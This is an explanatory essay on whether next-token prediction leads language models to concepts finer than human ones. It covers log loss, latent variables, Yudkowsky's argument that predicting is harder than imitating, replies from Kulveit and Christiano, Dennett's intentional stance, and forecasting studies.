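# Whether next-token prediction rewards latent variables finer than any human's

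## What it means for a model's variables to be finer than a person's

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learn by next-token prediction. Developers run the model over a very large body of text, mostly written by people, and adjust it to give high probability to each next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Nobody labels the diseases, lies or tired authors behind the text, but a model that predicts medical notes well has to learn something about diseases, because diseases help determine which words doctors write. Researchers disagree about how far this goes. Some expect good prediction to push a model past the concepts of the people who wrote the text, while others expect human concepts to remain the most efficient way to predict what people write.

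### Log loss and perplexity

Training starts from a model with random parameters. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how the model outputs, at each position in a text, a probability for every possible next token. The training program computes a loss from the probability the model gave to the actual next token, then changes the parameters slightly to make the true text more likely. The hope is that the regularities the model learns this way will also help it predict text it wasn't trained on.

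Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token and that a model gives probability 1/16 to "really" after "I", 1/4 to "like" after "I really", and 1/64 to "chocolate" after "I really like". (The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.) Minus the base-2 logarithm of each probability is 4, 2 and 6 bits. The average, 4 bits, is the log loss, also known as cross-entropy. In general, for a text of $T$ predicted tokens,

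$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Raschka uses natural logarithms, which would turn the 4 bits into about 2.77 nats, the same quantity in different units. Log-perplexity is another name for the log loss, and perplexity converts it back into a number of choices. Here the perplexity is $2^4 = 16$, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to pick among sixteen equally likely tokens.

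Doubling the probability of a true token always lowers the loss on it by one bit, whether the token is common or rare. If the model raised "chocolate" from 1/64 to 1/32, the average loss over the three predictions would drop by a third of a bit and the perplexity would fall from 16 to about 12.7. The loss grows without limit as the probability of a true token approaches zero. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z and so has infinite perplexity, however capable it is otherwise. A good predictor therefore has to keep some probability on typos, false claims and strange phrasing, because people write them.

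Greene points out that the bits also give the smallest amount of storage from which someone with the same model could recover the text exactly. This is why Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats training a predictor and training a compressor as the same thing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, warns that comparing losses between models takes some care, because models that split text into different tokens, or were trained on different data, get different scores for reasons that have little to do with how well they predict.

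### Latent variables in a case note

A latent variable is something that a text doesn't state but that a predictor uses to explain or predict the text. For example, a doctor's note might describe a nine-year-old girl who has been thirsty for three weeks, has lost weight and gets up at night to urinate. The doctor suspects type 1 diabetes but may never write the words, since any colleague who reads the note will recognize it. The disease still affects the rest of the note, making "ketones" and "insulin" likely to appear and "antibiotics" much less likely.

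Write $d$ for the disease. A predictor that uses it computes

$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{note}) = \sum_d p(d \mid \text{note})\; p(\text{next} \mid d, \text{note}).$$

Suppose the next word is "insulin" with probability 0.4 if the girl has type 1 diabetes and 0.01 if she has something else. A predictor that puts 0.9 on diabetes gives the word a probability of 0.361, while one that puts 0.1 on diabetes gives it 0.049. When the next word is "insulin", the better guess about the disease lowers the loss on that token by nearly 2.9 bits.

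A real model need not carry out this sum in any recognisable form. The definition requires only that something inside the model varies with the disease and feeds into its predictions. On one prominent theory, brains also learn by predicting their next input. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the parallel point that the best way for a brain to predict the sights and sounds of meeting a tiger is to know things about tigers.

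One note depends on many such variables, including the girl's age, the hospital's template and how rushed the doctor was. What the doctor believes the girl has and what she actually has are separate variables. The belief determines most of the wording, while the disease affects the note through the symptoms, the laboratory results and the course of the case. If the doctor is wrong, a predictor that tracks only one of these two variables will have a higher loss on some of the text than one that tracks both.

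### Splitting, estimating and having no concept

An ontology is the set of things and distinctions that a person or a model uses to represent the world. People who say that a model's variables are "finer than human" can mean quite different things, some of which don't require the model's ontology to differ from a human's.

A model might split a human category into smaller ones. Suppose medicine had a single category, type 2 diabetes, and its patients fell into five groups whose medical notes continue differently. One group would develop kidney problems early, for example, and another would have few. A model with a variable that took a different value for each group would separate patients whom the human concept treats as the same. Every patient would still have type 2 diabetes, so adding the probabilities of the five groups would give the probability of the human category.

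Or a model might estimate a human variable more precisely. From the first lines of the girl's note, a doctor gives type 1 diabetes a 60% probability and a model gives it 95%, and over thousands of similar notes the model's probabilities are more accurate. This can greatly reduce log loss, and it can save lives. But the model is making only distinctions that the doctor also makes. It could in principle out-predict every doctor using only the doctors' own categories, so superhuman accuracy is weak evidence of a superhuman ontology.

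Most radically, a model could have a variable for which people have no concept. Present-day examples are hard to give because describing one requires the concept, but there are past examples. A physician in 1600 had the word "diabetes" but knew nothing of insulin or the immune system. Type 1 diabetes arises when the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin. A variable for "the body's defences are attacking its own tissue" would group some of this physician's diabetic patients with some patients who have thyroid disease, and separate them from other diabetics. Subdividing "diabetes" would not have led to this variable, because the variable also applies to people without diabetes.

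Splitting a category and using an unconceived variable both change the ontology, unlike sharpening an estimate. The border between these two changes is blurry. Nobody has a name for "type 2 patients over seventy whose notes a tired junior doctor wrote at night", but anyone who reads the phrase understands which group it describes, so it is a split made from existing human concepts. A variable counts as lacking a human concept only if no reasonable combination of existing concepts picks it out. This test depends heavily on what counts as reasonable, since a long enough description can pick out almost anything.

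A model can encode a familiar variable in an unfamiliar way. The Astral Codex Ten essay describes how researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, looked inside the model to find how it predicts where a line of text will break. Claude has to track how many characters are already on the line. Using a separate internal direction for each count would take many dimensions, and using a single direction that grows with the count would be too imprecise. Claude uses something in between, a curve that winds through six dimensions, and it compares two such quantities by rotating one curve against the other. No person consciously does anything like this, but the variable is the position in the line, which any typist understands. Nobody would have designed this encoding, but its strangeness leaves open whether Claude has any variable that people lack.

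### Finer than whom?

"Human" is just as imprecise as "finer". A typical reader of the girl's note knows that diabetes exists and perhaps that it has two main types. A specialist also knows rare forms caused by a single gene and would look for different clues. The medical literature contains more distinctions than any specialist knows.

A model that separates type 1 from type 2 may already be finer than a typical reader, which is not very interesting. To be finer than the best expert, it must draw distinctions in the expert's own field that the expert does not. A model could also be finer than every individual by combining distinctions from different people. If it learned those of the dermatologist, the tax lawyer and the beekeeper, it would have a richer set of concepts than any one person has ever had, though none would be new to humanity. It is a much stronger claim that a model is finer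 than everything people have collectively written down, and only then would its concepts be foreign to everybody.

Experts also know things that the written record doesn't state. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is about to get worse without being able to say which signs suggest it. If the tone of the nurse's notes changes before the patient gets worse, a model could learn to use a variable that the literature never describes but that the nurse has.

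### Why the answer matters

If people want an AI system to pursue something they value, its objective has to refer to that thing. John Wentworth's post *The Pointers Problem* argues that this is difficult because human values are about latent variables in human models of the world. These are things people infer rather than observe directly, such as trees or other people's happiness. People care about the actual state of these things, not their own estimate of it. For example, they care whether a smiling person is secretly unhappy and whether a stranger they will never meet is well. An AI that predicts with different variables may have none that correspond to the things people value. Some human variables don't correspond to anything in the world, as when a person values the happiness of ghosts (Wentworth's example). Some of an AI's possible actions may also not fit a human model, just as genetic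 engineering might not have fitted a premodern thinker's. An AI that adopts the human model may therefore predict badly, but the things people value may be undefined in an AI that uses a different one. Wentworth does expect some variables to carry over. "Tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth and helps with prediction, so even an alien mind could recognise it.

How much translation an objective written in human terms would need depends on how the model's variables differ from human ones. If the model only estimates a human variable more precisely, the objective needs no translation. If the model splits a human category into several, the translation is the sum of the parts, provided someone can find them inside the model. Translation is hardest when the model's variables cut across human ones, because the model may have no exact counterpart to "happy" or "consented", only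 several approximations that agree on ordinary cases and diverge on unusual ones.

### What later training does to the evidence

Current systems do better than people in several fields, which does not settle the question because next-token prediction, or pretraining, is only the first stage of their training. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems and write code, among other things, and notes that pretraining loss does not depend on it. The reward can depend on whether a program runs or an answer is correct, so no human author need have known how to reach the solution.

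The effect is large. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how developers shifted from scaling up pretraining to applying large amounts of reinforcement learning to pretrained models, which produced OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that o3 and the earlier GPT-4o had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either (0.876, against 0.902 to 0.904) but scored only 137, according to Anthropic's figures as relayed by the Chinese commentator 极客慢生活 (2026) in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*. Among models whose parameters anyone can download, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that capability at a fixed perplexity still rises about 52% as fast as the best such models improve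 overall (95% interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this carries over to the leading closed models.

None of this shows that reinforcement learning creates new variables. In Raschka's view, pretraining equips a model with knowledge and later training lets it use that knowledge. If that is right, some superhuman results draw on distinctions that prediction had already built, but we cannot tell from the scores alone whether a result depends on those or on new ones created by reinforcement learning.

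Pretraining has also been improving quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's published log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. However, the test data come from OpenAI's own codebase, so the decline reflects better prediction of software and is weak evidence about predicting a doctor's note.

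The training text is also no longer purely human. Developers mix in text that other models wrote, and *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes datasets that developers craft to encourage good behaviour. A model trained to predict machine-written text is rewarded for capturing whatever distinctions the model that wrote it used, including any that came from reinforcement learning. A base model, trained only on next-token prediction, avoids the effects of reinforcement learning only if its developers kept such text out of the training data.

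## The argument that predicting text is harder than writing it

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that training scores a language model on the particular token that came next, and that guessing this token can take far more ability than writing it did. Yudkowsky's much-repeated argument answers the common expectation that a model will stop at human level because people wrote its training text. On that view, the model only learns to produce more text of the same kind, so training never requires an ability that people lack.

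He contrasts this with the generative adversarial network, an older kind of system in which one network makes samples and a second tries to tell them from real ones. The first network succeeds with any sample that looks real. But a language model gets a high loss if it puts nearly all its probability on a plausible word other than the one that actually came next.

### Causes the writer knew and the predictor has to infer

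Lists provide the clearest examples. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its prime factors, and one line reads "8051, 83, 97". The writer picked 83 and 97 and multiplied them, but a predictor reads 8051 first and has to recover the primes. If it knows only that the list uses two-digit primes, it has 21 candidates for the first one and a loss of about 4.4 bits. If it also knows that the smaller prime comes first, the size of the product leaves only 83 and 89, and the loss falls to one bit. If it can also divide 8051 by these candidates, the loss is zero. Yudkowsky says that GPT obviously won't manage this for large primes. His example is meant to show that no law limits a predictor to the writer's level of intelligence.

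The difficulty depends on the order of the numbers. If the list put the primes first, the predictor would only need to multiply. Tom Shlomi argues more generally, in a comment under Yudkowsky's essay, that a predictor that saw every cause before its effect would not need to outdo the process it predicts, but that texts often give the outcome before the details.

Hashes make the asymmetry more extreme. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, and cryptographers design it so that nobody can work backwards from the string. Someone who publishes a hash followed by the original text has only run the function forwards. To predict that text, the predictor has to break the function or guess likely texts and run each one through it. Another commenter reports that this example changed the minds of skilled Google engineers who had believed that models could not exceed human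 level because the internet is human-level.

Some writers only have to record what happened. The results section of a scientific paper depends on how the experiment came out, and a news story depends on the day's events, so a predictor has to guess these from the earlier text. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, an essay with the same thesis, suggests picturing the whole universe as the author of the internet, with humans as the parts that touch the keyboard. One reader of that essay adds that people wouldn't have needed to run the experiments if they could predict the results sections.

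The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's later book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), restates this argument with a medical report. In *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a patient has become confused and developed tremors, and the report is about to give the ammonia level in the blood. The doctor copies it from the laboratory result, but the model has to predict it, and assigns 70% to "elevated" and 20% to "normal". The report continues with "normal", so the model's loss is 2.3 bits, compared with 0.5 if the word had been "elevated", and training slightly weakens whatever in the model favoured "elevated". Yudkowsky and Soares expect many such corrections to make the model better at diagnosis than most doctors. The corrections can improve its diagnosis only as far as the earlier text contains clues. If 30% of patients with exactly this history have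 normal ammonia and nothing in their notes sets them apart, the best possible prediction assigns 30% to "normal" and 70% to "elevated".

Text also contains human mistakes. For example, a schoolchild who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will write 52 − 17 = 45. To predict the next answer on the worksheet, a model has to infer the faulty rule from the earlier answers. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who knows a person well enough to play that person's errors accurately without being prone to them herself.

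Some text took hours to write. A songwriter may choose the last rhyme of a verse first and then write three lines that lead up to it. The planned rhyme is the hidden cause of those lines, and the model has to guess it as it goes, with a fixed amount of computation for each token. Yudkowsky puts this at about 200 serial steps for GPT-4, "or however many layers it's got". Any error in predicting the first line has already raised the loss by the time the rhyme appears. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) gives a more recent example, a geometry proof with a symbol missing. A mathematician can tell from the sentence alone that the symbol must name a point, and can be nearly certain which point with the previous page and some knowledge of geometry. The predictor has to recover the argument that the author was making.

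Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, used a detective novel to explain why better prediction of the next word leads to more understanding of the text. In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), the transcript of a conversation with NVIDIA's Jensen Huang, he describes the last page, where the detective gathers everyone to reveal the murderer and the next word is the name. The novelist chose the murderer long before and planted clues accordingly, but the predictor has only the clues. If it considers six suspects equally likely, its log loss on the name is 2.6 bits. If it has solved the case and gives the right name 90% probability, the loss is about 0.15 bits.

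In Yudkowsky's last and most extreme example, someone asks you to make up random words and you say "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." He imagines a mind that hears the first three words, perhaps also reads your entire social media history, and gives "mongo" a probability of 20%. A predictor with no insight into you might have given it one in a million, so this mind's loss on that one word is more than 17 bits lower. It would have to recover whatever in your head produced those syllables. Yudkowsky says explicitly that GPTs were nowhere near this.

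### From a falling loss to unfamiliar thinking

Yudkowsky ends the essay by concluding that, since GPT's task is different from being a human and harder, it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do. This conclusion is much broader than any one of his examples supports. The reasoning has at least five steps, and each requires support that the previous step doesn't provide.

1. The loss keeps falling above human skill. For some text, a predictor with more than human ability would score better than any person could. The list of primes is enough to establish this.
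2. Training therefore pushes a model past human skill. This also requires partial successes, because training makes small changes in whatever direction lowers the loss. Factoring small numbers offers some, such as using the size of 8051 to narrow down its factors. A good hash function offers almost none, since a nearly correct plaintext produces a completely different hash.
3. Real models get past human skill. Whether they do depends on their size, architecture, data and computing budget, about which the loss function is silent.
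4. They get there by recovering the causes of the text. A model could also improve by memorising more of it or by finding regularities that work without the cause.
5. The model will not think as people do. For this, either the causes it recovers or its way of recovering them has to be unlike ours.

Most of the examples support the first step and, where partial progress is rewarded, the second, but they give little support to the last. A reader who reviewed *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* on the forum LessWrong noticed this, and objects that if the conclusion is about different thinking, it should matter mostly whether the task is different, and hardly at all whether it is harder. For example, a pocket calculator and a person can solve the same easy sum in quite different ways.

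Yudkowsky has one argument against the last step. He thinks that working out who is speaking, precisely enough to expect "mongo", is much harder than then saying "mongo". So he doubts that a model would consist mainly of machinery for being like any given human, plus a small part that picks which human to be. He compares this to chipping a flint handaxe, where nobody predicts how the stone will behave by being able to behave like stone. The comparison seems weaker for people than for flint, because people can reuse their own human machinery to predict each other, and often do so by imagining being in a friend's place, but they have no such machinery for stone. A model trained to predict millions of human authors might easily learn some machinery of that kind.

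### What a limited predictor spends its effort on

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, replied to *GPTs are predictors not imitators* within a day. Kulveit accepted that predicting the internet isn't capped at human intelligence, but called parts of the essay's reasoning confused or wrong.

Kulveit's first objection is that human brains also predict their sensory input, and that this task has no human-level ceiling either. A friend of his analysed the collider data that led to the detection of the Higgs boson, which required the friend's brain to have a predictive model of huge numbers of particle collisions, as processed by detectors and computers. Predicting one's senses perfectly would require understanding everything in the observable universe that can be understood. If neither task has a ceiling, the lack of one can't be what makes the model think differently from us.

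Kulveit thinks the differences between humans and models lie in their data, architecture and limits. He thinks these could lead a model to think as a human would or to predict human output in a highly non-human way, but neither result follows from the loss function. Similarly, we learn very little about human minds from the fact that people would be rewarded for predicting winning lottery numbers and that some try.

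A predictor with limited computation, memory and data has to use them where they lower the loss most. Kulveit therefore considers the "mongo" example misleading. In his view, a mind that could assign the word a 20% probability belongs to the realm of "weird and incomprehensible Gods", while a merely very smart one would notice that the context calls for random words and focus on predicting other text. Most of that other text is mundane. Ward A, in another comment under the essay, gives the example of a sentence about a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of Kenya. People care whether a model knows "Kenya", but predicting "capital" after "the" counts just as much toward the loss.

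Kulveit roughly divides errors into systematic and random ones. The child's faulty subtraction is systematic, and the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to run the process that produced it. For 83 − 46, the model can subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column and get the child's answer, 43. Because the model reaches the wrong answer by the same steps as the child, the comparison to an actress is weaker, at least for errors of this kind. The model may still have the correct method available for other purposes.

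Random errors contain no pattern that a predictor could use. If a typist mistypes one word in every 200 at random, the best prediction at each word is a 0.5% chance of a slip. The uncertainty about whether a slip occurs then adds an average loss of 0.045 bits per word, which no amount of intelligence can reduce. But what counts as random depends on what the predictor can see. If slips become more common as the typist gets tired, a predictor that tracks tiredness can do better than one that doesn't. Tracking a finer variable could therefore help predict some errors that look random to a reader. Kulveit's division doesn't settle how many such errors there are.

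Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that "being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task". He agreed that GPT's task isn't harder than every task one might see a human brain as attempting. He was addressing people who think that a model trained on human text can't get any smarter than the text. Kulveit agreed that those people are wrong, but still thought that the comparison confused a task with a level of performance. GPT-4 would fail at predicting a person's visual input well enough to live as a human, and a human would fail at predicting text as well as GPT-4 does, so there is no obvious way to rank the two tasks.

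The dispute came up again when LessWrong users reviewed the essay. One commenter argued that Kulveit was looking at the lowest possible loss while the essay was about the slope: at a human level of ability, greater ability still lowers the loss. Another wrote that the task is harder than being a human in the sense that humans haven't reached the best possible performance at it either, and added that this is true of practically all tasks, including chess and calculating digits of pi. Yudkowsky confirmed that this was what he meant. This reading makes the claim very hard to dispute but much less informative about concepts, because a machine could beat every human at calculating digits of pi without having any idea that mathematicians lack.

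### Encrypted rock-paper-scissors

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed with the essay that one should expect GPTs to think very differently from humans and, in the limit, to become much smarter. But he doubted that the difficulty of the task meant much for the models of the time. He gave the example of a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, encrypted with RSA, a scheme that relies on the difficulty of factoring large products of primes. Playing perfectly would require breaking the encryption, so in that sense the game is far harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. Yet a player who ignores the encrypted message and moves at random wins a third of the time, and it would be odd to say this player is making progress on an extremely hard problem.

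A predictor that knows only that the three moves are equally likely has a log loss of 1.58 bits on the opponent's move, and one that breaks the encryption has a loss of zero. A predictor can therefore reach 1.58 bits without breaking the encryption. Christiano similarly thought that reaching GPT-4's loss on text was probably much easier than reaching a human level at the things humans do, whatever a perfect score would require.

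Unlike in the encrypted game, a predictor of ordinary text can improve gradually. A reader who knows that a detective novel has six suspects can rule out the butler before working out who did it, and each such inference lowers the loss. According to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025), mainstream language models have in the last few years become much more accurate than people at predicting the next word. The encrypted game is therefore a poor argument that models will stay at or below human skill, but it does give us good reason not to infer a model's abilities or concepts from what a perfect score would require, since the model may never approach one.

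Christiano also raised the possibility that a model does much of its most useful thinking by copying the reasoning steps people write down. The loss alone isn't enough to determine whether this is true.

### Greater skill without finer variables

In nearly all of these examples, people already have the concept that the predictor needs. The list-maker knows the two primes and the novelist knows the murderer. A teacher could describe the child's subtraction rule, and every hospital laboratory measures ammonia. A model that recovered all of these would make more precise estimates but would still use the same concepts people do.

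Models can also get their advantage in more ordinary ways. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* highlights their better long-term memory of the training text and better short-term memory of the words just read. A model that remembers a speech word for word will predict its next sentence far better than a person who heard the speech once, even with no insight into the speaker. Kulveit calls GPT-4 "width superhuman" because it models the writing of all humanity, which is too much for any one person. He expects humanity as a whole would do significantly better than GPT-4 if each person studied one other person in depth and predicted only that person's text.

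In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a similar gap with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after training on human games and on games against itself. They concede that people could see AlphaGo as applying human-level skills more consistently, without using any patterns new to humans. They respond with AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from games against itself and surpassed the top players in three days. That is good evidence that human strategies don't limit what a machine can learn, but AlphaGo Zero had no human text to predict, and the rules of Go determined whether it won.

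Two of the restatements do involve a concept that the writer lacks. The supplement's *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* describes an AI trained only on text from before 1601 that has to predict each entry in the astronomer Tycho Brahe's journal. Brahe repeatedly recorded the position of Mars, which sometimes seems to reverse direction across the sky. He never found the law behind this motion, but Johannes Kepler later used his data to discover that planets move in ellipses. Training would strengthen any part of the AI that predicted the reversals correctly, whether or not Brahe could have understood it. AGI Friday's 2026 newsletter *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* uses case notes on a new disease. Doctors record a bat farmer's cough and later his fever without knowing what connects them. The newsletter argues that to predict the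 fever reliably, a model will "at some point" build a theory of the disease.

These examples support finer variables much better, because the useful variable could be one that no author of the training text has. But the argument relies heavily on the phrase "at some point". Astronomers before Kepler predicted the position of Mars with circles that moved on other circles, and adding more circles can fit the observations ever more closely without producing an ellipse. The loss on Brahe's journal depends only on the predicted positions. It would favour the ellipse if the ellipse were easier to learn from limited data or predicted later entries better. According to a note in the supplement itself, language models trained on orbital trajectories fail to apply Newtonian mechanics.

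*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) explains how next-token training in particular can miss a hidden cause. In one of its tasks, a model learns to write triplets from a family graph, each consisting of two siblings followed by their parent. The natural way to produce a triplet is to choose the parent first and then two of that parent's children, even though the parent is written last. The paper argues that next-token training tends to miss this plan because the model easily learns to predict the parent from the two children already written. It then learns to predict the second child directly from the first, even though this takes more data. For $m$ parents with $n$ children each, learning through the parent takes on the order of $m \cdot n$ examples, while learning which child follows which takes on the order of $m \cdot n^2$. With 100 parents and ten children each, that is roughly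 1,000 examples against 10,000. With enough data, a model could predict the triplets well without planning from the variable that produced them.

The step from greater skill to finer variables requires a further premise. A limited model must predict some text most efficiently by using a distinction that people don't make, and training must find that distinction before settling on a human concept or a shortcut. Brahe's journal is a favourable case because Brahe recorded positions he couldn't explain, so the numbers contained information about the orbit beyond what he understood. Much other text gives a model less direct access to the world. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, which Kulveit's reply cites, places people in Plato's cave, watching shadows on the wall, and GPT in a second cave, where it can learn about the world only by listening to their conversations. For example,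 a doctor who writes a summary has already sorted the patient's complaints into symptoms and diseases that doctors recognise.

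## The argument that human text keeps a model's concepts human

Most writers sort the world into familiar categories before they describe it. For example, a reporter decides which events make a story and picks words that readers will understand. On the anchoring view, this keeps the concepts of a model trained on such text close to human ones. There are at least four reasons to think so, and they rest on different facts, so if one fails, the others may still hold.

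### Beliefs and desires as a cheap summary

The simplest reason is that human concepts helped cause the text. When a tenant writes to her landlord that the boiler is broken and she wants it mended by Friday, she chooses her words using concepts like "boiler", "broken" and "Friday". A predictor with the same concepts needs to carry only a few facts from the first half of her letter to the second. One that described her by the state of each nerve cell would have to track billions of quantities to make much the same predictions.

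The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what things will do. The physical stance applies the laws of physics to what a thing is made of. The design stance assumes that a thing will work as its maker intended, so anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it. The intentional stance treats a thing as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will do what serves those wants.

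Dennett then takes up an objection from another philosopher, Robert Nozick. Martians who were good enough at physics could predict people without the intentional stance. They would see Wall Street as clouds of particles rather than brokers and bids, and could still calculate the closing Dow Jones average days ahead. Beliefs and desires might then be only an aid for slower minds. Dennett answers that the Martians would miss a real pattern, which exists whether or not they need it. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict the exact motions of his fingers as he dials, but they don't see that countless other motions, by other people, would have placed the same order and moved the market in the same way.

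An imagined prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling shows what a limited predictor gains from that pattern. Both watch Mrs. Gardner answer her telephone. She repeats that the caller is coming home early and bringing the boss to dinner, and asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop on the drive within the hour and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating every turn of the journey, including the braking that prevents a crash at a junction five miles away. A Martian who lacked the intentional stance could not explain how the Earthling succeeded without those calculations.

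A language model is in the Earthling's position, with a few sentences to go on, a fixed amount of computation for each token and no access to the particles. If a limited predictor has to put its effort where it lowers the loss most, as Kulveit argued, then modelling beliefs and desires is a good use of that effort, because it improves prediction a lot for little computation.

But log loss depends on the exact words, which the intentional stance predicts worst. Dennett concedes that it can't predict a trader's exact decisions or the exact sequence of words in a politician's speech, though we may use it to predict with confidence that the politician will side with the unions. He considers this lack of detail a strength because it lets us chain predictions together, but most of a next-token predictor's loss comes from that detail.

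In Dennett's chess example, a typical position has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are any good. Suppose there are 30 legal moves and the player is equally likely to choose any of the six good ones. Knowing that she wants to win then cuts the log loss on her move from 4.9 bits to 2.6. To get below 2.6 bits, a predictor needs other information about her, such as which openings she learned as a child or how tired she is. Dennett grants that fatigue and malfunction produce behaviour that beliefs and desires can't describe.

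Human concepts therefore give the first large saving, but other variables could help with what remains. Most of the obvious candidates, like habit and tiredness, have ordinary names. Dennett gives one reason to expect variables without names. He imagines a customer who asks for some baked beans and a waiter who asks how many. He argues that language often forces people to state beliefs and desires more exactly than they hold them. A patient who rates her pain as six out of ten may have had nothing so definite in mind. If the word on the page is a rounded version of the state that produced it, a predictor might do better with a variable for the unrounded state.

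### Reasoning copied from people

Another argument for anchoring is about how a model thinks, regardless of which concepts would best summarise the text. In a comment under Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano asks whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or does that thinking by predicting what a person would say.

Suppose a news story is about to report whether a central bank raised interest rates. To predict the journalist's next word, a model might work out the likely decision from the state of the economy and the bank's past decisions, in whatever terms help. Or the model might have learned how economists reason in writing, so that it writes out the same kind of reasoning and reaches the right conclusion for the same reason an economist would. In this second case, the model does its good thinking in human concepts because it copied the steps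 from people who used them.

Christiano proposed asking the model to predict the outcome of the news story directly, then to predict a person's step-by-step thoughts about what will happen next. If the model gave the true outcome a probability of 55% when asked directly and 75% after writing out the person's thoughts, a significant part of its ability would come from having learned what people say when they reason. If the direct answer were better, the model would have information that the imitated reasoning didn't use. Christiano expected some of both. He thought models have a lot of tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack, which favours the direct answer, but that copying human steps would be the most useful way to apply models to most economically valuable work.

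Even if the written reasoning did better, the result would be ambiguous, because every token the model writes gives it another pass through its network. The gain might come mostly from this extra computation rather than from the human content of the steps. Separating the two would require a comparison with equally long reasoning that didn't imitate a person.

Two studies of forecasting come fairly close to Christiano's test, but their results conflict. In *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, Pham and Cunningham (2024) asked GPT-4 about events of 2022, after its training data ended. It forecast them more accurately when it wrote fiction in which characters looked back on the events than when it answered directly.

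Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tried something similar with twelve models, mostly newer ones, on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. One prompt asked for a probability, and the other asked for a script in which two well-known forecasters, Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock, discuss the question after the event. The models saw summaries of the same news articles with both prompts. Lu measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Eleven of the twelve models did worse with the script. The score of OpenAI's o3 rose from 0.135 to 0.199.

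This is weak evidence against the idea that models think best by imitating people. Lu's direct prompt also told the model to consider factors that might move the forecast up or down, so both conditions encouraged human-style reasoning. The script prompt described the two forecasters as never wrong, which may have made the forecasts overconfident, and the Brier score penalizes overconfidence heavily. None of the twelve models was a base model. A cleaner test would use a base model, leave out the invented celebrities, and vary only whether the reasoning comes before the answer.

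The best reply to this reason for anchoring comes from Christiano himself, who concedes that in the limit a model would have no use for copying a person's steps, except for the tiny bit of extra computation they provide. For example, a model that can already predict what the central bank will do doesn't need to simulate an economist working it out. So this reason applies only up to some level of ability, which could differ between subjects. Christiano expected AI to transform the world well before it reached the limit, so he regarded the question as empirical.

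### What pooling does to concepts

A model learns from millions of writers, so its concepts might be human without being any one person's. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. In this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants. The account also holds that the technology passes on and reorganises what people learn by perceiving the world and by forming and revising new theories about it.

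The statistician Cosma Shalizi, writing as CRS (2025), points out in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* that a model can respond sensibly to a prompt it has never seen because it treats different-looking contexts as similar and combines what followed them. This pooling also determines which distinctions the model ignores. If application letters continue in much the same way whether the applicant's hobby is sailing or riding, the model loses little by treating the two alike. Farrell and colleagues, Shalizi among them, add that large models tend to be most accurate in situations that are common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. A model may therefore miss a distinction that only a handful of specialists draw, which would leave its concepts coarser than those of the best experts.

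Pooling can also reveal things that no contributor could see. Suppose a company is in trouble and its employees have begun to apply for jobs elsewhere. Each applicant knows only their own application letter and each employer reads a few, but someone who had all the letters could notice that people from this company have started to write about "new challenges". Farrell and colleagues suggest using large models to find patterns "invisible to any particular human". Their comparison with markets also supports this point, since the price of copper reflects mine closures, new factories and much else, though no trader knows all of it.

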